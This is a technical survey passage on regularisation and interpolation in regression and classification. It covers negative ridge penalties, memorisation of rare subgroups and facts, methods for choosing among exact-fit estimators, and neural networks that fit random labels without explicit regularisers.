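Suppose k strong features with variance 1 carry the whole signal. An analyst who used only these features would do best with a ridge penalty of kσ²/‖β‖² on the summed squared errors. The weak features already supply a penalty of about τ, their summed variance, so the best addition should be

λ = kσ²/‖β‖² − τ

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula of this form and notes that it can be zero or negative.

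With a negative penalty, longer coefficient vectors lower the penalised error. When there are more features than observations, the vector can grow indefinitely without changing the fit, so the penalised error has no minimum. Negative ridge instead means putting a negative λ into the ridge formula, β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

Take 1,000 observations, 10 strong features and 100,000 equal weak ones with a summed variance of 1,000, and let σ² and ‖β‖² both be 1. The subtraction gives λ = 10 − 1,000 = −990, which goes too far. The weak features give XXᵀ eigenvalues between about 810 and 1,210, and a λ near −810 would bring the smallest to zero and make the coefficients infinite. Well before that point, the weak coefficients grow and add noise to new predictions. Large-sample formulas give these approximate values:

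| Added penalty λ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.26 | 0 |
| −300 | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| −560 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| −700 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 8.4 |

The best penalty is about −560. It remains negative until the noise variance is about 11 times the signal variance.

The training error in the last column is zero only at λ = 0. The residuals are λ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, so a positive penalty leaves the fit short of the responses and a negative one makes it overshoot them. In this example, exact fit predicts better than any positive penalty, but the best penalty is negative. Its fit is far from interpolation, with a training error twice the noise variance.

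A negative penalty only partly offsets the harm from including 100,000 irrelevant features, since least squares on the 10 strong features alone has an excess risk of about 0.01.

### Rat livers and handwritten digits

In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used ridge regression to predict ten clinical chemistry measurements from gene activity in the livers of 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and close to the lowest for four others. They tried only positive penalties here, so these data show that a penalty can be useless but not that a negative one would help.

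In a simulation, again with 64 observations, the best penalty was negative whenever there were more than about 600 predictors. Every predictor had the same effect on the response, every pair had a covariance of 0.1, and the signal variance was ten times the noise variance. With 1,000 predictors, the best penalty was −150. In that case, the direction in which all the predictors rise together has a variance of 101 and carries the entire signal, while the other 999 directions each have a variance of 1 and together shrink the estimated signal by about 13%. The gain from the negative penalty was small, with excess risk falling from about 0.26σ² to 0.24σ² according to the large-sample formulas.

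Kobak and colleagues also created the excess penalty deliberately. They began with 50 predictors, for which the best penalty was 31, and added random features unrelated to the response, each with variance 1. Once there were more features than observations, adding more random features first lowered the error of the exact fit and then raised it. The best added penalty changed from positive to negative at about the number of features where this error was lowest.

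Their last example used 64 images of handwritten digits, each turned into 2,000 random features, to predict the digit's value. The average error, taken over only 80 of the 100 training sets, was lowest at a penalty of about −80. In the other 20, XXᵀ had an eigenvalue below 100, and the error became enormous when the negative penalty nearly cancelled it. An analyst who uses a negative penalty therefore needs to check the smallest eigenvalue of each training set.

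### Conditions for a negative penalty

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out when the best penalty is negative as p and n grow in proportion. Increasing λ always reduces variance, so the sign of the best λ depends on how λ affects the bias.

If stronger features also tend to have larger coefficients, any positive penalty increases the bias. The best penalty is then negative when noise is low and becomes positive as noise rises. If stronger features tend to have smaller coefficients, the best penalty is positive even without noise, because the minimum-norm solution relies too heavily on features that carry little information about the response. If feature strength and coefficient size are unrelated, the best penalty is proportional to the noise variance, so it is never negative. With fewer features than observations,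 the best penalty is never negative in any of these cases.

In one of their designs, a quarter of the features have variance 5 and the rest have variance 1. If the squared coefficients are proportional to these variances and p = 2n, the best penalty under their formula is negative only when the noise variance is below about 2% of the signal variance. With p = 10n, the limit rises to about 24%, because having more features increases the implicit penalty.

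Wu and Xu also let the penalty differ between directions. The best weights, which the analyst seldom knows in practice, are inversely proportional to the average squared coefficient in each direction. With these weights, the best overall λ is positive whenever there is noise. A negative optimum therefore results from penalising all coefficients equally when the strong ones need less shrinkage than the weak ones.

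Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring p and n to grow in proportion. They considered k equal strong features and q equal weak ones. Ignoring constants, a suitable negative penalty multiplies their bound on the bias from the strong features by n²/(kq) while leaving the variance bound at order k/n. With 1,000 observations and 10 strong features, the bias bound doesn't improve when there are 100,000 weak features, but it falls 100-fold when there are 10 million. The benefit matters only if noise is low enough for bias to dominate the error. They compared error bounds and didn't locate the best penalty exactly.

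When feature variances fall quickly, the weak features supply too small a penalty, and the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett call for a positive explicit penalty, though it can be tiny. In one of their examples with n observations, a penalty of n e^(−n^(1/3)), about 0.05 when n is 1,000, is enough for the error to vanish as n grows.

Later work clarifies what a negative penalty can and can't do. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derived an equation for the best penalty when new responses come from the same inputs as the training data:

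λ Σ sⱼ²cⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ)³ = σ² Σ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + λ)³

Here sⱼ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ and cⱼ is the component of β in the corresponding direction. As long as every sⱼ + λ is positive, both sums are positive, so λ must be positive. An exact fit has no bias at its own training inputs, so a negative penalty has nothing to correct there and can help only at new inputs.

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, studied problems with fewer features than observations, where the signal lies in weak directions. They found that when the analyst has already set a positive penalty too high, the best adjustment to it can be negative. This is compatible with Wu and Xu's result, because lowering an excessive penalty is different from making it negative. The finding does not concern interpolation, since their method requires a setting in which an exact fit is normally impossible.

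*Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) combines a negative penalty with gradient descent that stops after a finite time. Its model has one group of equally strong features and another of much weaker ones, and r is the ratio of the weak features' variance to the strong features' variance. The excess risk is at most of order r with this combination, but at least of order √r with negative ridge alone. Methods that only shrink keep a bias that does not vanish as r approaches zero. For r = 0.0001, the two rates are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The best method in this comparison includes a stopping rule, which is a form of explicit regularisation.

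### The cost of not fitting

A negative best penalty shows that an estimator can shrink too much, but not that a good estimator has to fit its training data closely. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied whether a close fit is necessary in *Memorize to Generalize*. They looked for the estimator with the lowest excess risk among all those whose average squared training error is at least ε². If this constraint raises the excess risk, good prediction requires a closer fit.

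In their main model, the features have equal variances, p/n tends to γ > 1, and the coefficient vector is random with mean zero and an expected squared length of 1. They first considered estimators that are linear in the responses. If the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed, the results extend to essentially all estimators.

Without the constraint, the best estimator is ridge with a penalty of pσ² on the summed squared errors, the same tuned ridge as before. Its training error is the threshold. If ε² is below this value, the constraint costs nothing, because tuned ridge already satisfies it. Above the threshold, every eligible estimator predicts worse than tuned ridge. For small noise, the threshold is about

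σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ)

In the earlier low-noise example (σ² = 0.01 and γ = 2), that is about 0.0002, roughly fifty times below the noise variance.

Splitting the training responses into the n patterns given by the eigenvectors of XXᵀ/p shows why the threshold depends on σ⁴. A pattern with eigenvalue s has a response variance of s + σ², where s comes from the signal and σ² from the noise. Ridge leaves a fraction σ²/(s + σ²) of each pattern unfitted, so the average squared residual is σ⁴/(s + σ²). The eigenvalues average 1, so when noise is low, nearly all the variation in a typical pattern is signal, and an estimator whose average squared residual equalled the noise variance would also discard signal. With fewer features than observations, some patterns would contain only noise, and a good estimator could leave those unfitted.

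Finding the best estimator above the threshold is a non-convex problem, but it has a quadratic objective and a single quadratic constraint, so Cheng and colleagues could solve it exactly with a Lagrange multiplier ρ. The solution multiplies the tuned ridge coefficients by

I − ρσ²(I − ρXᵀX/p)⁻¹

where ρ is zero at the threshold and grows with ε². The extra misfit goes mainly into the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, where a given training error requires the smallest change in the coefficients. For the low-noise example, their formulas give the following values.

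| Estimator | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm exact fit | 0 | 0.5100 |
| Tuned ridge | 0.0002 | 0.5096 |
| Best with training error of at least 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.5100 |
| Best with training error of at least σ² | 0.0100 | 0.5113 |
| Ridge with training error σ² | 0.0100 | 0.521 |

Any estimator that leaves more than about a quarter of the noise unfitted therefore predicts worse than the exact fit. In this model, an estimator must nearly interpolate the data to reach the lowest possible error. Exact interpolation is also acceptable, because its error is only about 0.0004 higher than that minimum. A small positive penalty still predicts best, and when noise is low its advantage over the exact fit is about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³).

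The requirement is strict, but breaking it can add little excess risk. An estimator with a training error equal to the noise variance can come within 0.0017 of the best excess risk. That gap is still a sizeable part of the roughly 0.01 of excess risk that does not come from unrecoverable signal. Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap eventually grows at least in proportion to the training error.

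The argument requires low noise. In the earlier noisy example, the training error of tuned ridge was 61% of the noise variance, far from interpolation. The theorem extends to features with unequal variances, but only if the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest stays bounded. Cheng and colleagues note that their bounds do not cover kernel regression or features whose variances fall towards zero. They also assume that strong features have no larger coefficients than weak ones, which rules out the negative penalties of Kobak and colleagues.

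### Rare subgroups

Close fitting can also help if the population contains many small subgroups. Cheng and colleagues describe Feldman's 2020 study of classification into several classes, where the data come from many subgroups, a large share of them rare, and knowing the correct label of one subgroup gives a learner almost no information about the label of another. Feldman proved that the best possible prediction then requires memorisation, meaning that the prediction for a training example depends strongly on whether the learner was trained on it.

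For example, suppose half of a population belongs to 10,000 rare subgroups of equal size, and an analyst collects 10,000 cases, each with one of two equally common labels. About 3,000 of the subgroups then appear exactly once in the training data, and about 15% of new cases come from these subgroups. A learner that ignores single examples can only guess on these cases, so it gets half of them wrong, or 7.6% of all new cases. Even if 10% of training labels are wrong, a learner that memorises the single examples gets only 10% of these cases wrong, or 1.5% of all new cases.

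The argument applies only when there is no other relevant data. In a subgroup with 100 training examples, a majority vote would almost always find the correct label, even though it would not fit the mislabelled examples. The best learner therefore has to fit the rare examples closely but not necessarily the common ones, so the argument does not show that interpolating the whole data set is optimal. A penalty could still help if it averaged within common subgroups without overriding single examples from rare ones.

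### Learning rules and facts together

Feldman argued that memorising an example helps a model to predict other members of its subgroup. Some facts, such as the past tense of an irregular verb, don't help to predict other examples, but people still want a model to recall them. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a problem in which a learner has to generalise and also memorise facts like these.

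Each training label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − φ it follows a rule, the sign of a linear function of the inputs, and with probability φ it is a random fact. The training data do not mark which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues test whether the learner applies the rule correctly to new inputs and whether it returns the right labels for the facts it saw in training. If they tested only new inputs, the facts would be ordinary label noise.

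They studied kernel ridge regression with many inputs, where the kernel matters only through two numbers. For a kernel K(t) that depends on the normalised inner product t of two inputs, these are a = K′(0), the strength of its linear part, and b = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0). The second number is the extra height of the kernel on the diagonal, which acts as an implicit penalty, as in the earlier high-dimensional Gaussian example. The best penalty for learning the rule is

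λ = max{a(π/(2(1 − φ)²) − 1) − b, 0}

This is again the required penalty minus the one the kernel already supplies. The factor in brackets is a noise-to-signal ratio. A linear function can explain a share 2(1 − φ)²/π of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise. Even with no facts, the ratio is 0.57, because a linear function cannot match labels that jump between −1 and +1.

For the Gaussian kernel e^(t − 1), a is about 0.37 and b about 0.26. The best penalties are then as follows.

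| Share of facts φ | Penalty needed | Penalty from the kernel | Best added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 4.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

When the two penalties are equal, as at 4.4%, the exact fit recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as kernel ridge regression can with any of these kernels and any positive penalty. With fewer facts, the kernel penalises too much. Zero is still the best non-negative penalty, but another kernel would learn the rule better. Farné and colleagues did not consider negative penalties, although the formula would give one here if it had no lower limit of zero. With more facts, a positive penalty improves the rule, but the learner forgets some of the facts.

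Other methods can learn the rule better than kernel ridge regression. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training cases per input variable, the lowest error on new inputs is 20.8% for kernel ridge regression and 20.1% for the best possible classifier. With the hinge loss, a measure of error common in classification, a positive penalty improves on exact fit even for the most suitable kernel, and one such penalised fit reaches 20.3%.

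Farné and colleagues also tried kernel ridge regression on photographs. The labels for cats and dogs followed the rule, while cars received random labels, which were the facts to memorise. The kernel width that gave the best exact fit differed from the width that gave the lowest error with a tuned penalty. For these images, as for the hinge loss in their theory, no single setting was best for both recalling the facts and learning the rule.

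## How can one choose among estimators that all have zero training error?

An analyst who wants an exact fit still has to choose a bandwidth, a kernel width, a number of features or a norm. The best choice depends on the noise and the regression function, which are unknown, and the training error is zero for every candidate.

The usual correction to the training error doesn't help either. Several classical criteria add an estimate of how much lower the training error is than the error on new responses at the same inputs. For an exact fit, this difference is always 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance, so every interpolating estimator gets the same score.

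### Bounds on the gap between training and test error

Classical learning theory relies on bounds for the gap between an estimator's training error and its test error, the error on new cases. If the gap is small, a low training error implies a low test error. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that no such bound can be small for an estimator that interpolates noisy data. If even the best possible classifier mislabels 15% of new cases, an interpolating classifier mislabels at least 15% of them and none of its training cases. The gap is therefore at least 15 percentage points, however large the sample. Under squared error, the gap is the noise variance plus the excess risk.

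A bound on the gap between training and test error could still rank interpolators if it followed the gap closely, but the known bounds are too loose. One of them, due to Xu and Raginsky, depends on how much information the fitted model retains about its training data. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, shows that every interpolator retains all of the label noise, which sets a minimum value for this bound. In Nikolaou's main example, the lowest achievable error is 15%, and the bound can't fall below about 45%, whether the classifier's excess risk is 0.1% or 13%.

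Stability bounds have a similar problem. They bound the gap between training and test error by the largest change in loss that replacing one training case can cause at any point. An interpolator has no error on a case while that case is in the training set, and an ordinary prediction error once it is removed. With noisy data this change isn't small, even if predictions elsewhere barely move. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) sketches a proof that some interpolators with small excess risk have no small stability bound of this kind.

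### Held-out data and cross-validation

Held-out responses are informative because the estimator was not fitted to them. Their noise adds σ² to every candidate's expected squared error, so it does not change the ranking. The adaptive local polynomials described earlier use held-out data in this way.

Holding out data also shrinks the training set, which matters a lot near the double-descent peak. In the equal-variance example with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the minimum-norm solution has an excess risk of about 10.4 when there are 1,000 observations and 1,100 features. Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 800 observations at a time, which raises p/n from 1.1 to 1.375 and lowers the excess risk to about 4.0, so it would badly underestimate the error of the final fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on 999 observations and so largely avoids this bias.

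For ridge regression, a single fit gives all n leave-one-out errors. Let S be the matrix that turns the responses into fitted values. The error in predicting yᵢ from the other observations is

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

For an exact fit this is zero divided by zero. Hastie and colleagues resolve it by rewriting both parts. With a penalty λ on the summed squared errors, the numerator is λ times the i-th entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, and the denominator is λ times the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The factor λ cancels, and letting it go to zero gives

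leave-one-out error = [(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

Suppose two observations have features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 3 and 0. The minimum-norm solution fits both exactly, but the formula gives leave-one-out errors of 3 and −1.5. Refitting without each observation in turn gives the same errors. The fit to the second observation alone has coefficients of zero and predicts 0 for the first, while the fit to the first alone has coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 0) and predicts 1.5 for the second.

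The same formula works for kernel interpolation, with the matrix of kernel values in place of XXᵀ. The calculation is even simpler for a singular kernel, because the analyst only drops the case's own term from the weighted average.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry in the denominator with the average of them all. At λ = 0 it becomes

n yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y / (tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹)²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The guarantee of Hastie and colleagues for cross-validated ridge kept the penalty away from zero. According to Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, Patil and co-workers removed that restriction in 2021. They proved that the largest difference between the generalised cross-validation score and the true prediction error, over a whole range of positive, zero and negative penalties, tends to zero. If the score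 is within δ of the true error at every penalty, the penalty with the lowest score has a true error within 2δ of the best. An analyst can therefore let the data decide whether to interpolate.

The result requires p/n to tend to a constant other than 1 and the feature variances to stay between two positive constants. Negative penalties must stay far enough from the point where the ridge formula breaks down. These conditions exclude the benign sequences of problems in which the weak variances shrink to zero. Shinkyu extends the result to responses that are not quite linear in the features, provided the nonlinearity vanishes as the sample grows.

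In Shinkyu's simulations with 100 observations and between 10 and 4,000 features, ridge tuned this way predicted about as well as ridge with the best penalty, and considerably better than the lasso. But the true coefficients were all equal, which favours ridge over the lasso. For averages of several ridge fits, *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) proves similar guarantees for penalties from zero upwards, except at the ratio where the error of the unpenalised fit diverges.

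### Stored noise and expressed noise

Held-out labels can be scarce, and they are as noisy as the training labels. If an estimator's true error rate is 15%, its measured error on 100 held-out cases has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between many good candidates. Nikolaou proposes a measure that needs new inputs but not their labels.

One way to choose among estimators with zero training error relies on the distinction between the noise that a classifier stores and the noise that it expresses. Entropy measures both. A label that is 1 with probability q has an entropy of −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits, which is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when both values are equally likely.

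Stored noise is the information a fitted model contains about the training labels beyond what the inputs provide. If H is the average entropy of a label given its input, n labels contain nH bits. Anyone with an interpolating model and the training inputs can reproduce every label, so every interpolator stores exactly nH bits.

Expressed noise is the entropy of the prediction at a new input as the training sample is redrawn. It is zero if every training sample leads to the same prediction, and one bit if the predictions split evenly between two labels.

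In Nikolaou's example, one feature with eight values determines the correct label, and 16 binary features are irrelevant. Each label is wrong with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the informative feature. With 4,096 training cases, every interpolator stores about 2,437 bits of noise. Nikolaou compared five classifiers, all with a training error of 0.1%. These errors come from repeated inputs with conflicting labels, which no classifier can fit.

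| Classifier | Expressed noise (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Single full-depth tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The memorise-and-smooth learner returns the stored label if a new input matches a training input. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the roughly 500 training cases with the same value of the informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new cases match a stored one, and the memorised noise rarely affects predictions. The learner only works because Nikolaou specified which feature was informative. It shows that an estimator can fit noisy training data exactly with little effect on its predictions for new cases, but it isn't a practical competitor to the forest.

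The link between expressed noise and error is simple when there are two labels. If η(x) is the probability of label 1, the excess risk at x is

|2η(x) − 1| × P(prediction differs from the more likely label)

If the classifier's most frequent prediction at x, over repeated samples, is the more likely label, then the probability in the formula is the chance that the classifier departs from that prediction, which rises with expressed noise. If the most frequent prediction is the less likely label, the classifier is biased at x, and low expressed noise makes it choose the wrong label more consistently. In 120 synthetic experiments, some with classifiers that did not interpolate, excess risk had a rank correlation of 0.96 with expressed noise and 0.14 with training error.

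### Choosing by disagreement

An analyst can estimate expressed noise from one data set by training each candidate separately on two halves of the data and counting how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled inputs. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same mislabelled case tend to make the same mistake near it, so their disagreements understate the noise. Five-fold cross-validation has this problem, since each mislabelled case is in the training sets of four of the five models.

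Nikolaou tested this on 15 real data sets with three kinds of added label noise and five random repetitions of each, making 225 trials. The candidates were six classifiers designed to interpolate. The table gives the average extra error on correctly labelled test cases compared with the best candidate, and the computing time relative to using a single held-out set.

| Selection method | Held-out labels? | Extra error (percentage points) | Relative cost |
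|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 8.5 | – |
| One held-out set | Yes | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | Yes | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Yes | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| Disagreement between two halves | No | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Disagreement among five overlapping folds | No | 1.01 | 5.1 |

Disagreement between halves matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. It did worse than cross-validation when one class was mislabelled more often than the other, because such mislabelling biases all the candidates in the same direction, and a shared bias does not show up as disagreement. The data sets had at most 2,000 cases each, so the results may not carry over to large neural networks.

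The advantage disappeared when Nikolaou added 13 other classifiers, many of them regularised. Choosing by disagreement alone then favoured rigid classifiers that were consistently wrong, and its extra error was 7.5 points, compared with 2.0 for five-fold cross-validation. Restricting the choice to classifiers that fit the training data exactly did not solve the problem, because it removed the best candidate in 85% of cases. That candidate was usually a regularised classifier that did not interpolate.

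Regression is harder because any bias adds to the squared error, even a bias too small to change a classifier's decision. Nikolaou measured bias and variance exactly for a standard synthetic problem with 500 training cases, in units of the variance of the noise-free response.

| Interpolating method | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nearest neighbours, weighted by distance | 0.307 | 0.032 | 0.338 |
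| Extremely randomised trees | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.148 |
| Laplace-kernel interpolation | 0.039 | 0.119 | 0.158 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.205 | 0.615 | 0.820 |

The method with the lowest variance has more than twice the excess risk of the randomised trees. On 11 regression data sets with 12 interpolating candidates, choosing the candidate with the lowest variance meant choosing the 25-neighbour method in 107 of 110 cases. The average extra squared error was 0.095, compared with 0.012 for two-fold cross-validation, which requires about as much computation.

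### The regularisation-sharpness trade-off

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, score exact fits without held-out data. Their criterion measures how probable the observed responses would be if the coefficients had been drawn at random and the model had to fit exactly.

For the minimum-norm solution the calculation is short. If the coefficients are independent normal variables with variance v and y = Xb, the responses are normal with covariance vXXᵀ. Multiplying the negative log-density of y by 2/n and dropping constants gives

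ln v + (1/n) ln det(XXᵀ) + ‖β̂‖²/(nv)

because yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y equals ‖β̂‖², the squared length of the minimum-norm solution. The best v is ‖β̂‖²/n, which leaves

ln ‖β̂‖² + [(1/n) ln det(XXᵀ) − ln n]

Lower values are better. The first term, the regularisation term, is small when the solution is short. The bracket, the sharpness term, measures how quickly the training error grows when the coefficients move away from the exact fit. Multiplying all the features by the same constant raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so changing the units of all the features together has no effect.

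Large-sample formulas show how the criterion behaves in the double-descent example with r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| p/n | Regularisation | Sharpness | Criterion | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.677 | −0.665 | 2.012 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 1.393 | 0.237 | 1.630 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 0.223 | 1.502 | 1.725 | 4.25 |
| 100 | −2.812 | 4.600 | 1.788 | 4.96 |

The criterion ranks all four fits correctly, whereas the norm alone would select the last one. This example favours the criterion because the coefficients have no preferred direction among the features, as the criterion assumes.

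Hu and Hodgkinson tested the criterion on eight real data sets by varying the number of random features beyond the interpolation point. For the minimum-norm solution, the rank correlation between the criterion and test error was about 0.80 on a set of body-temperature measurements and at least 0.98 on seven sets of images. Beyond the peak, however, test error often falls steadily as features are added, and in those cases counting features would do as well, so the high correlations are weaker evidence for the criterion than they seem. A comparison with polynomial features is more informative, because there the criterion stopped falling as features were added, in line with the poor test error.

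The trade-off depends on the norm. For the ℓ₁ norm, both terms fall as the number of features grows, so there is no longer a trade-off between them. For the ℓ₃ norm, the criterion exists only for up to three times as many features as observations. Whatever the norm, the criterion assumes an exact fit, so it can't be used to tell whether a penalised fit would predict better.

### Is the simplest exact fit the best one?

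According to many explanations of successful interpolation, the learning method picks the simplest function that fits the data, and simple functions predict well. Simplicity may mean a small norm, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these explanations rely on the authority of an older rule without the theorem that supports it.

The older rule concerns classes of functions. For classification with two labels, the capacity of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. If the capacity is finite, then with enough data the gap between training and test error is small for all members of the class at once, whatever population the data come from. The members themselves needn't be simple. A short list of very complicated functions has low capacity, while the class of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though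 α is its only parameter.

The newer rule compares individual functions, and its result depends on how the analyst describes them. In the earlier example of a single observation with features (1, 2) and response 5, the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2), and the second feature contributes 4 of the predicted 5. If the analyst measures that feature in units ten times larger, its value becomes 0.2, and a different function becomes the simplest one that fits the same data. In this new minimum-norm solution, the first feature contributes 4.8 of the 5.

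Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a notion of simplicity to good prediction in general. They consider two possible exceptions, bounds based on norms and bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed. The norm-based bounds again apply to classes of functions, and are usually too loose to be useful for interpolators. The compression-based bounds are sometimes informative, but only if the functions that fit real data happen to be compressible.

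The earlier kernel results support their position and also show that the rule can be wrong. When the number of input variables is fixed, the smoothest exact fits are inconsistent, while the spiky fit of a singular kernel reaches the minimax rate.

Some theorems nevertheless prove low excess risk for particular exact fits, such as the singular-kernel theorem for smooth regression functions and the effective-rank theorems for signals in a few strong features. These theorems rely on what Sterkenburg and colleagues call local assumptions, which justify a preference in one kind of problem but not in general. The classical theorem doesn't guarantee low error without assumptions either, because a class of low capacity may contain no good function, but the analyst can then see the problem from the high training error. When the assumptions behind an exact fit fail, the training error is still zero,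 so it doesn't reveal the failure.

Error on held-out data can reveal poor prediction when training error is zero for every candidate, and the classical theorem applies to a choice made this way. Once fitted, the candidates form a small class relative to data that none of them has used. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 held-out cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, guarantees with 95% probability that all 100 measured error rates are within 6.4 percentage points of the true ones. With 10,000 cases the margin is 2.0 points. This holds for any population and any mixture of interpolating and penalised candidates, as long as the held-out cases come from the same population as future ones.

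## Do neural networks generalise without explicit regularisation?

Neural networks prompted much of the theory of exact fit, because large ones often fit all their training data and still predict well. A common explanation was that the network's design, or a regulariser added during training, kept it from simply memorising the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using data that a network could only memorise.

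### Fitting random labels

Inception, a network with about 1.6 million weights, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after every photograph had been given a random label. It matched all the random labels, but on new photographs it was right 9.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Training needed no change of settings and took longer than with the true labels by only a small factor. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger version of Inception matched 95% of random labels.

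When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. The networks therefore learned whatever pattern remained while also fitting the noise.

These results rule out the idea that the networks predict well because they can represent only a limited set of functions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, such a limit would have caused a high training error on the random labels. Fitting arbitrary labels doesn't require a large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n training points with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 100,000 weights.

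### Switching the regularisers off

Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on the true labels with and without three common regularisers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is the same as a ridge penalty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network classified correctly.

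| Network and data | All regularisers | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| Inception, ImageNet | 77.8 | 73.0 | 67.2 | 59.8 |

Only the ImageNet network used dropout. On CIFAR-10, removing every regulariser lowered Inception's test accuracy by about three percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from removing data augmentation. Switching from AlexNet to Inception improved accuracy more than any regulariser did.

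Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every CIFAR-10 run in the table, with or without weight decay. The networks therefore still fit the labels with weight decay, but it changed which exact fit they reached, much as the bandwidth does for a singular kernel.

The regularisers mattered far more on ImageNet. Without them, test accuracy fell from 78% to 60%, while training accuracy rose from 92% to 99.5%. Stopping early also helped. The unregularised network's test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%, although choosing the peak from the test results somewhat overstates the gain.

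Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap between training and test error. It is unnecessary in the sense that an unregularised network classifies 60% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, though the network may still predict better with regularisation. Their evidence that it is insufficient is that an ImageNet network with weight decay and dropout still fit 91% of random labels. But AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so a regulariser can prevent memorisation in some networks.

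The true labels of CIFAR-10 are also nearly all correct. The experiment therefore tests exact fit on data with little label noise, where ridge regression improves least on the minimum-norm solution.

### Weight decay that leaves the fit intact

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, studied the training process to find out why a regulariser can improve prediction without lowering training accuracy.

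Image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by making its weights larger, which pushes each q towards 1. Weight decay stops that growth, so the loss stays above zero even though every predicted label is right.

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the steps are noisy, and the noise fades only as the loss approaches zero. By keeping the loss up, weight decay keeps the noise going. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that on average the network then behaves as if it were minimising

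penalised loss + ησ²‖J‖²

where η is the learning rate (the step size), σ is the scale of the noise, and ‖J‖² measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The last term is implicit regularisation, and weight decay helps to set its strength.

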